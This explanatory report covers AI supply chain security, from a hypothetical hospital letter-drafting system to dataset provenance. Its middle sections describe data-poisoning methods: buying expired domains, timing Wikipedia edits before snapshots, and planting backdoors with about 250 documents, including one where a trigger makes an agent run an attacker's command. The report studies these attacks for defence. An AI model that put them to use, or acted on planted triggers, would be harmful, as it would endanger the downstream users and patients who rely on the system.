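# AI supply chain security from training data and third-party models to hardware

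## What an AI supply chain contains and why it has grown complex

An AI supply chain consists of the suppliers, components and services that go into building and running an AI system. A component is any part the builder obtains from elsewhere, such as a dataset, a trained model, a software package, a chip, or a service running on someone else's machines. Suppliers are upstream of the organisations that build on their work. Most companies and public bodies that use AI do not train their own large models. They buy, download or rent the parts and put them together, so a mistake or an attack at one supplier can reach every organisation downstream.

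In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the AI supply chain as a network of organisations, because one company may sell to another and also buy from it, and because user data often flows back to model developers. They ran automated searches for public documents about 36 large model providers, covering November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, or 4,520 on a stricter count that drops the rarely mentioned ones. When they checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, they confirmed 45 in full, and for four of the other five they could not check the source. The relationships therefore look mostly sound. It is harder to judge how many are missing, since private contracts leave no public trace and the map is densest around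 the big providers where the search began.

### The layers

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, divides the chain into five layers.

- **Hardware** covers the processors that do the arithmetic, the servers that hold them, and the firmware, which is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip or a board.
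- **Compute infrastructure** is the cloud platform or private cluster on which people train and run models. It includes the automated pipelines that fetch software packages, test them and install them.
- **The AI core** contains the data, the training algorithm and the resulting model.
- **Deployment** takes in whatever moves a model from the laboratory into daily use and manages it there, such as the software that serves its answers.
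- **Integration and user interfaces** connect the model to people and to other programs, often through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides the supply chain differently from the five layers. It puts software in its own group and separates the machines that train a model from those that later run it. That separation draws attention to a step the five layers leave out. Developers often shrink a model before putting it on smaller hardware, for instance by storing its numbers at lower precision. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the shrinking itself triggers harmful behaviour that an attacker had planted.

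Plexal and the Oxford centre also list eleven "grey zones" where control over the chain is fragmented or unclear. The list includes outside annotation services, because errors in their labels are hard to trace once a developer has trained on them. It also includes pre-trained models, whose behaviour the buyer inherits without fully understanding it, and AI tools that staff use without approval, which will not appear in any inventory of suppliers.

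### A hospital's assistant for discharge letters

Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts discharge letters, which tell the patient and the family doctor about the diagnosis, the treatment and the medicines to take at home. Its IT department chooses an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The department gets its copy from a model hub, a site where developers publish models and datasets.

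The hospital then sends several thousand old letters to a contractor, whose staff mark the diagnoses, the doses and any errors. The department fine-tunes the model, which means training it further, on these annotated letters. It rents accelerators, the specialised processors that AI work requires, to do this. Doctors dictate their notes to a hosted speech service, which returns text. An open-source gateway library passes requests between the hospital's records, the model and the speech service, and holds the access keys for all three.

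| Component | Direct supplier | Suppliers of that supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Model developer | Publisher of web data; labelling firm; cloud company used for training; maintainers of the training software |
| Downloaded copy of the model | Model hub | Storage company |
| Annotated letters | Annotation contractor | Agency for freelance annotators; vendor of the labelling software |
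| Gateway library | Volunteer maintainers | Maintainers of ten other packages; the registry that distributes the library |
| Rented accelerators | Cloud company | Chip designer; server manufacturer; firmware supplier |
| Speech service | Speech company | Developer of the speech model; seller of voice recordings; the hospital's own cloud company |

The hospital has six direct suppliers. The right-hand column lists 24 more, one of which is the cloud company again, so the letter-writing tool depends on 29 separate parties. This count covers only two steps of the supply chain. The chip designer relies on a factory to make its chips, and the ten packages import other packages. Of the 29 parties, the hospital has probably negotiated a contract with three: the contractor, the cloud company and the speech company. The model, the hub and the library came with standard terms that it could accept or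 reject.

The repeated cloud company has only one line in the table, but if it fails, the hospital loses both drafting and dictation, although the two looked like separate purchases. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, draw a typical chain in which one provider appears at three points, and they expect such overlap to grow as the market consolidates around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Competitors can also share a data supplier. According to news reports collected by Cen and colleagues, the data-labelling company Scale AI was supplying training data or labels to Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta at the time of the reports.

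Any such table also goes out of date. In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's cloud, but the newer dataset shows OpenAI also serving its models through Google's.

### Why reuse is cheaper, and what it hides

Cost explains most of the growth. Smith and Ingram observe that most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data, so they use public or commercial datasets. Building an advanced model also takes scarce expertise and a great deal of storage and computing power. Firms were already outsourcing parts of training before the current generation of models. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports that outsourcing accelerated rapidly after 2022, when general-purpose models meant that businesses no longer had to train a powerful model from scratch. The invented hospital needs several thousand letters and some rented machine time, whereas training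 its own language model would require a large share of the public web and a research staff.

Reuse on this scale depends on modularity, which means dividing a large system into self-contained parts. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) trace modularity to the software engineering of the 1970s, when programmers adopted the principle of "information hiding". A programmer who uses a module needs to know its interface (what to send it and what it returns), while its implementation (how it works) stays hidden. In a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder and Nafus explain that modularity is attractive because it lets people build large systems even though nobody understands every piece.

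Each party in the speech service's supply chain can do its own job well and still know almost nothing about the parts two steps away. The hospital sends audio and receives text, but it can't tell from that exchange which model did the transcription, whose recordings were used to train it, or whether the speech company replaced it last week. The speech company sees only the interface of the model it adapted.

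Dividing the work among specialist firms still has advantages, and the security case for it may be strong. A cloud company can employ people just to maintain firmware, but a hospital can't, and one that built everything itself would have many more places to make a basic mistake. When the maintainers of a popular library fix a fault, every user can have the fix the same day. *AI Supply Chains* stresses that this division of work is "not inherently harmful", since it cuts costs and lets each firm concentrate on one product.

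The measured evidence on modular software is mixed, and it concerns errors more than attacks. Widder and Nafus cite studies, several from the 1980s, in which modular programs needed fewer repairs and were easier to repair. Other studies in their review found that too many small modules create problems of their own, some at the interfaces. These studies don't settle whether a specialist secures its part better than the buyer would, though it probably often does. But the buyer has to choose the specialist without seeing how the part was made, because the interface hides it, and bad updates arrive through the same channel as good ones.

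Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack modularity and redundancy, whereas Widder and Nafus describe them as modular. They can both be right because "modular" has two meanings. AI components are modular in that their inner workings are hidden, but they are much less modular in the manufacturing sense, where a factory can swap one maker's bolt for another's. If the hospital replaced its model with another developer's, it would have to fine-tune again and retest every kind of letter, because the two models would behave differently on the same input. A supplier found to be unsafe may therefore stay in place for months.

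### Who answers for a fault

Widder and Nafus studied how modularity affects the people who build the parts of AI systems. They interviewed 27 of them, from companies, universities and open-source projects, about harms their work might cause downstream. The participants readily acknowledged that harms could occur, but almost always said that dealing with them was the job of others in the chain.

One man who worked far upstream compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machinery and whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels. "I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer in the middle of the chain, who had assembled a translation system from existing parts, did not accept full responsibility for the framework he had built on and said final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the system. Even a technical lead close to the end user, at a company that sells virtual-reality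 software to the defence industry, described his programme managers as a buffer between engineers and users and thought he should not be part of customer conversations at all.

These interviews were about bias, privacy and military use, so applying them to tampered components is an inference. An engineer who considers the flaws of a borrowed framework to be someone else's responsibility has the same reason not to check it for planted faults. But engineers may be more willing to take responsibility for security. The virtual-reality lead counted security risks in the code among his own worries because a failure would make his company look bad. The sample was also small, recruited partly through personal contacts, and included one woman.

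Cobbe, Veale and Singh reach a similar conclusion from the structure of the market rather than from anyone's attitude. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organisation can no longer see its own chain. An organisation usually knows the parties it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step beyond them. The hospital cannot see how the speech company built its model, and the speech company does not know that doses from its transcripts end up in a letter. So often no single party knows enough about both how a component was made and how it is used to assess the risk, whatever duties the law assigns. Providers add to the difficulty with standard contracts that disclaim liability and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service.

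*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may be unaware of a risk that arose upstream, and each has a plausible counterpart in the hospital:

- A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The speech company might treat the source of its recordings as a trade secret.
- A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. One of the contractor's annotators might have misread the same abbreviation in four hundred letters.
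- The risk may come only from the combination. Suppose the speech service writes doses out as words, which is harmless, and the fine-tuned model, trained on letters with figures, tends to leave such words out. Neither supplier has delivered a faulty product, and the patient's letter lacks a dose.

In a chain with few records, any of these can produce what Hopkins and colleagues call a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every participant can plausibly blame another.

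For some faults, Cobbe and colleagues are too pessimistic in calling effective risk management "difficult if not impossible" under these conditions. By testing the assembled system on a few hundred real dictations, the hospital would find the missing doses without learning anything about its suppliers. Such testing works on faults that show up in ordinary use, but it is much less effective when someone has deliberately kept the fault from showing up there.

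Among other remedies, Widder and Nafus suggest that customers routinely question their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods do, and back the questions with contracts. They also consider abandoning modularity and building each system with the people who will use it. Their example is a patient intake form that took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of less frequent ones. Few buyers will accept that pace, so questions and contracts are more realistic, but they reach only the suppliers with whom the buyer has a contract.

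Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre surveyed participants before a workshop in September 2025. Of the 18 who responded, from 13 organisations, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance.

The percentages correspond to 14 and 5 of the 18 respondents, not to a count of the 13 organisations, so an employer with several respondents was counted more than once. The sample was also far from random, since the respondents were connected with a workshop on AI supply chains and their organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the Oxford centre itself. Even a random sample of 18 would leave a range of uncertainty from about 55% to 91% for the visibility figure and from roughly one in eight to one in two for the vendor figure. A change of vendor over "compliance" also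 need not involve a defective component. The survey is decent evidence that poor visibility occurs in large, security-minded organisations, but it cannot support an estimate for hospitals or for business in general.

### Why a model is harder to check than ordinary software

Buyers of ordinary software also have hidden suppliers, and they have developed methods for checking what they receive. Three properties of AI models make those methods less effective.

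A model's weights are lists of numbers, often billions of them, and no single entry corresponds to a rule such as "copy the dose from the chart". Reviewers therefore can't inspect weights the way a programmer reads source code to find the line that sends a file to a stranger. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), co-sealed by agencies from the United Kingdom, the United States and five other countries, warns that malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing for this reason.

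An ordinary program processes data according to rules its programmers wrote, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data during training. Anyone who can edit the hospital's annotated letters can therefore change how the assistant writes without touching the code, and a review of the software would not reveal the change.

Finally, rebuilding a model is expensive. With conventional software, a buyer can sometimes build the program again from published source code and compare the result with the file the supplier delivered, which is called a reproducible build. For a large model, the buyer would need the original training data, which developers of open-weight models often do not release, and would have to pay for the whole training run again. The hospital could afford to repeat its own fine-tuning, but it could not repeat the training of the underlying model. Even an honest repetition may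 give slightly different weights, because small differences in arithmetic between machines accumulate.

Much of the defence therefore relies on evidence about the file and its history. A **cryptographic hash** is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different fingerprint. If the model's developer publishes the hash, the hospital can compare it with the hash of its own copy. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the developer calculated the hash, but it cannot rule out earlier tampering.

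A **digital signature** also links the file to a person or an organisation. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file. The signature's reliability depends on how well the developer protects the secret key, and a valid signature does not show whether the model is any good.

**Provenance** is the record of where a component came from and what was done to it, such as who collected the letters, who annotated them, and which version of the model the department fine-tuned. A complete record would include changes made before publication, which a hash cannot detect. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, methods for tracking every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development.

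Two kinds of attack recur in AI supply chain security. In **data poisoning**, an attacker changes or adds training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Sometimes mislabeling examples is enough, such as marking malicious files as harmless in a virus detector's training data. The resulting model may be worse at everything, which the buyer might notice. In what the Australian guidance calls **model poisoning**, an attacker with access to the finished model alters its weights directly.

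A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Smith and Ingram illustrate it with a 2017 experiment in which researchers poisoned the training images of a system that recognises road signs. The system then mistook stop signs with a small yellow square on them for speed-limit signs. In the hospital, the trigger could be an unusual phrase in a dictated note, and the hidden behaviour a wrong dose. A trial on five hundred ordinary letters would miss the backdoor unless one of them contained the phrase.

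## Poisoned training data collected from the open web

The hospital's open-weight model was first trained on a large collection of public web pages, and its developer had no contract with the people who run them. Anyone who can change some of those pages before the developer copies them may be able to change the model. Most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker had this access and studied what they could do with it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could get poisoned material into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that material a language model must be trained on to acquire a backdoor.

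### Image datasets that contain no images

Developers train image models on captioned pictures, but many of the largest datasets list each picture's web address and caption instead of including the picture. Users run a program to download the pictures from those addresses. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures directly. LAION-5B, for instance, lists five billion addresses, and the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes.

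The list stays the same after publication, but the pictures can change. Someone who downloads the dataset in 2023 gets whatever each address serves then, even if the maintainer saw something else there in 2021. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference "split-view poisoning". The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list, but can choose the picture paired with a caption.

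An attacker can do this without breaking into a website, by buying expired domain names. Owners rent domain names for limited periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and every picture address on it. In 2022 the team looked up all the domains in ten datasets and found expired ones in each. Expired domains held 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a 2021 list of about 400 million pictures, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. Older lists generally had a larger share of images on expired domains, but a new one was vulnerable too. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images for less than 1,000 dollars.

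At 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). That price is for whichever images are cheapest. An attacker with a particular aim needs images with suitable captions, so the team allowed a budget of up to 1,000 dollars when it tested what such an attack would do.

The researchers ran that test on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained one model that matches pictures with words. In one test, they tried to make the model give ten chosen pictures the wrong name, and it did so for six. In the other, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as indecent, and it flagged nine. Twenty targets in a single training run are too few for a reliable success rate,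 but they show that an attacker can succeed without the control over captions that earlier experiments had assumed.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for pictures. They answered every request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nothing that anyone else used. They counted only visitors who behaved like someone downloading a whole dataset, and identified more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

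The researchers also checked whether anyone else had already tried the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), where they had the original images to compare, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but that check was weaker. They had kept only numerical summaries of the original images, and they sampled only a few thousand of the domains with at least one changed image, which numbered about 4.2 million out of 5.6 million. Their last copy of LAION-400M dates from August 2022, so the search does not cover later downloads.

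### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia has a different weakness, which comes from the snapshots developers use for training. It forbids automated copying of the live site and instead offers a complete snapshot twice a month. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever the page contained when the copying program reached it. Because the copying follows a regular, public schedule, an attacker could time an edit to land just before a page is copied. Carlini and colleagues call this "frontrunning poisoning".

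The researchers compared past snapshots with Wikipedia's edit history, without making any edits themselves, and estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English edition would have ended up in the snapshot. Across the language editions they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These estimates don't account for the bans and rate limits that would stop somebody from editing thousands of articles in a day, so they are more useful as the chance that one edit gets through than as the share of the encyclopedia that one person could corrupt.

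The proposed defences give editors time to undo a malicious edit before it reaches a published snapshot. The team calculates that if Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, about 89.5% of them would be safe from an edit made at a random moment. Holding a snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with about 50% for a five-minute wait. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem before the study came out. Both measures still depend on an editor recognising the bad edit, and a small, plausible one in a rarely visited article may stand for a long time.

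### Publishing hashes with the list

The defence for address lists is to publish a cryptographic hash of each picture beside its address, so that the download program can discard pictures that don't match. The team wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six, including LAION-400M and CC3M, then began publishing hashes. The researchers also added an option to check the hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Anyone who trains on one of these six datasets can turn the option on.

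Rejecting pictures that no longer match their original hash discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched, so a user who checks strictly keeps a third of the original dataset. The other 1.8 million had changed since 2018. Sites resize pictures, compress them again or upload sharper versions, all of which change the hash. A search for attackers by Carlini and colleagues suggests that nearly all of the changes were this kind of harmless maintenance. LAION-400M made its hashes optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. "Perceptual" hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture to match one.

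Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, had published hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them. Three further datasets released after the study first came out did not include hashes.

The reviewers who accepted the study for a leading security conference in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no new flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The objection is fair as a comment on scientific novelty, but buyers' risk depends on what maintainers and developers do in practice, and a well-understood defence won't protect buyers if nobody uses it.

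A matching hash can't rule out tampering that happened before the maintainer recorded the picture. Language models are especially exposed to such early tampering because their developers use broad web crawls such as Common Crawl, where there is no trusted earlier version to compare with and no editors watching for changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many independent sites, but leave the details to future work.

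### How many documents a backdoor takes

An attacker who can place text in a crawl must still place enough of it to affect the model. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, added varying numbers of poisoned documents directly to the training data. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers among a model's weights). The models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to about 260 billion tokens for the largest model and 12 billion for the smallest.

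The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared in its input. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training, without first turning the model into an assistant. They had each model continue 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the output was visibly damaged.

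The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The team tested nothing in between, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere from 100 to 250 documents. Charts that Anthropic published with its own summary show that, with 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor last and ended with a perplexity rise of about 240, while the two largest reached rises of 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for the four models nearly coincide.

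Several controls support the finding. The researchers trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. A larger model is normally trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it is also better at learning from few examples, which might cancel the dilution. Changing the amount of text while keeping the size fixed separates these two effects, and the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

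A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The team took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from a saved halfway point. The share of poisoned text varied from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same training step made them somewhat less effective. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly left the language unchanged, so someone who used one by accident would probably notice nothing.

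The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When the researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the language switch, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The hospital's annotated letters are also a fine-tuning set, and 90 altered letters in a set of 5,000 would be less than 2%. A wrong dose may be harder to teach than a change of language, so the number of examples needed could differ, but a contractor's employee could try it without access to the open web.

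### Why a fixed number changes the risk

Earlier experiments set the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, gave the attacker 0.1%. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger datasets are harder to poison because the attacker has to write more. The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two assumptions, with a third dataset added for illustration.

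| Training data | Documents needed to fill 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 10 trillion tokens (illustration) | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

One person could write 250 web pages, but six million would take an organised campaign and would probably attract attention. A larger dataset also takes in more sites where an attacker might place those pages. The comparison slightly exaggerates the change, because 0.1% had worked in earlier experiments but nobody had shown it was the minimum.

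A fixed number also makes defense harder. Suppose a developer's filter removes 90% of poisoned pages from the ten-trillion-token dataset. The attacker would then have to publish 60 million pages under the percentage assumption, but only 2,500 under the fixed number. Reading a random sample is unlikely to reveal the attack. If every page were as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would hold about six billion pages, and a sample of a million would have roughly a 4% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned pages.

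Anthropic argues that the result helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty was always getting a page into the training data, and an attacker who could guarantee that one page got in could make that page longer. This is reasonable, and the 2025 study didn't test how hard it is to get a page in. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that this can be cheap for image lists. For text, the difficulty depends on which pages a developer's filters keep, and developers of large models seldom publish enough about their filters for an outsider to tell.

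There are other reasons not to apply the figure of 250 documents directly to current models. Thirteen billion parameters is a moderate size, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues. Producing gibberish is also a crude behaviour to teach. Previous work found it harder to plant insecure code or switch off a model's safeguards, and harder behaviours may require more documents.

Theorists have not agreed to measure poisoning by the number of documents either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) cites a formula by Subramanyam and colleagues (2026) that depends on the poisoned fraction of the data. The formula extends the laws that predict a model's general performance from its size and training data, so it needn't contradict a result about one hidden behaviour. Bad data may well lower overall quality in proportion to its share of the training data while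 a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues found that further training often erased a backdoor. Training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. When they then taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor almost vanished. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. However, this training targeted the behaviour they had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know to target. The team said it had not demonstrated a complete attack that lasts through realistic later training.

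In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data and the usual later training stages to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, which is far more serious than making a model output gibberish.

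The backdoor survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts and the smallest on 13.1%, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in other text, the largest model's rate fell to 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of unpoisoned models, so a buyer who ran those tests would not have detected the backdoor.

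The attack was much weaker at lower poison rates. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, it succeeded on 20% of prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%, which was 2,500 documents. More poison should not lower the success rate, so differences as small as that between 0.8% and 1.4% are probably noise, as Hu and colleagues also think. They used about 1,000 test prompts, so 1.4% means that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on about 14 prompts. This is far less reliable than the effect that 250 documents had on gibberish.

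The 2026 study adds evidence that later training cannot be relied on to remove the effects of poisoned data, at least in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Attack success also rose with model size in every configuration. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but that remains open because they tested only three sizes, the largest of them small by current standards. The study doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as training data grows, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text. It is also not independent of the earlier work, since Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three studies and Javier Rando of the last two.

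Like the 2025 team, they inserted the poisoned documents directly into the training data. They cite Graf and colleagues (2026), who found that such content can get through realistic pipelines for collecting web text. Since clean data can't be guaranteed, they also recommend restricting what an agent may do, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

The hospital can apply that advice by preventing the drafting model from sending letters or changing records, and by having a doctor check each dose against the chart. It can also ask the model's developer which crawls and snapshots it used, whether it verified hashes where they existed, and how it filtered anonymous pages. Good answers would suggest that an easy attack is less likely, but the training data could still contain a few hundred bad pages, because the developer has no practical way to rule them out.

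## Training datasets whose origin is missing or wrong

If developers cannot keep every bad page out of their training data, they need a way to find the affected datasets and models after someone discovers a problem. This requires a record of the data's provenance, but few public datasets have a usable one. Often nobody recorded the source, and in other cases people who later copied the data dropped or contradicted the original record.

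### An audit of 1,858 datasets

Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators. The paper is named after a volunteer group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers. The datasets came from 44 collections that developers commonly use for fine-tuning. The most popular collection had about ten million downloads a month.

The team concentrated on licences, the terms on which owners let others use their data. For each dataset, they gathered the licence information from the paper, the collection and three websites: Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Papers with Code, an index of research. An annotator then looked for a licence that the dataset's own authors had given to the data rather than to the code published with it. If there were several, the team used the strictest. Volunteers also searched about 500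 papers for the original sources of the text, because large collections tend to cite other people's papers and leave out those sources.

| Website | Showed no licence | Agreed with the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the search, 31% of the datasets still had no licence, so the datasets' creators had published more than half of the licences missing from each site, but nobody had copied them there.

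In the last column, the team counted a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one, which accounts for 217 of the 505 cases on Hugging Face. A cleaner test uses only the 462 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use. The annotators confirmed that listing for 176 of them, found no licence on the data for 164, and found that the authors had allowed only non-commercial or academic use for the other 122. A company that trusted the label would have broken the authors' terms for about one dataset in four. Some of those cases may rest on a judgement call, since the team treated OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence, and lawyers dispute whether that ban binds third parties.

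Mahari and colleagues attribute many of the errors to contributors who mistook the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data. Licensing practice was also improving. Only 12% of the datasets released in 2023 lacked a licence, compared with 50 to 80% in the years before 2022.

A wrong licence is a legal problem and doesn't mean that anyone has tampered with the data. It still matters to a security team, because the licence is one of the shortest entries in a dataset's record and the one lawyers care about most. If it gets lost in copying, the name of the annotation firm or the date of the crawl is unlikely to be preserved any better.

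### How copying and merging lose the record

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how accurate licensing information was lost at each step for one dataset, Books3. The dataset contained 196,640 books from Bibliotik, a pirate library. It circulated under the MIT licence, which lets people reuse software almost without conditions, although the books' copyright holders had not given that permission. Developers trained models on it, including Claude, LLaMA and BloombergGPT, and offered those models under their own terms, so the models' users no longer saw even the incorrect MIT licence.

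In 2023 the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents copyright holders, forced the withdrawal of the Books3 dataset. A US federal court later held, in a case against Anthropic, that training on the books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars. The liability depended on where the copies came from, which the licence did not show.

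Merging datasets loses a different part of the record. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets for later-stage training, then the documentation of their sources, and so on back. They found 430 datasets joined by 971 links. One of them, Caco-1.3M, contains 38% of the problems in Omni-MATH, a mathematics test that developers use to compare models. The problems came from two other datasets that Caco-1.3M's creators had merged, so a model trained on Caco-1.3M gets an inflated score on the test.

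Poisoned examples could spread the same way, and merging datasets can also duplicate them. In another collection, open-instruct-v1, 46% of the entries were exact duplicates because its creators had added both a dataset and a larger one that contained it. In the previous section's experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, so accidental duplication may help an attacker.

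Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset through a model to an application, to see how often licence information is lost. In 62% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. "Share-alike" terms require anyone who adapts the data to pass on the same conditions. Where all three had a licence, these terms reached the application in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95% for permissive terms.

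Not all of these are breaches of contract. Courts have yet to settle whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data, and if it doesn't, a share-alike clause in the data's licence may not bind the model's developer. The totals also count a popular dataset once for every application it reaches. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for about 90% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was trained on data without one, so correcting the records of a few hundred datasets would repair most of the chains.

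### Permission that changes after collection

Even an accurate record can go out of date. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy pages in bulk, which pages they may take. The initiative's later study, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), found that in less than a year, the owners of sites supplying about 5% of the text in C4 and other major web collections had used robots.txt to block crawlers. Terms of service placed some restriction on nearly 45% of the text. The gap exists partly because crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, while terms of service are written in prose.

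*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined CommonPool, a list of image URLs taken from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's crawler obeys robots.txt, yet 353,000 robots.txt files on the listed sites named it. Owners most likely added these restrictions after the crawl. Someone who downloads the images today with a crawler of a different name will not trigger the restrictions and may never learn that the owners objected. A dataset's record therefore needs the collection date and the permissions in force at the time, and users who want to respect later refusals have to check again.

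### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

Thiel (2023), then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, identified 1,008 working links to known or likely child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a dataset of image links that developers had already used widely. The non-profit LAION took the dataset down in December 2023, the same day that Thiel reported the findings in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. It urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove those links.

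LAION pointed out that it distributed only links, but users had downloaded the pictures for training. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full set "absolutely" had illegal material unless they had taken extraordinary precautions.

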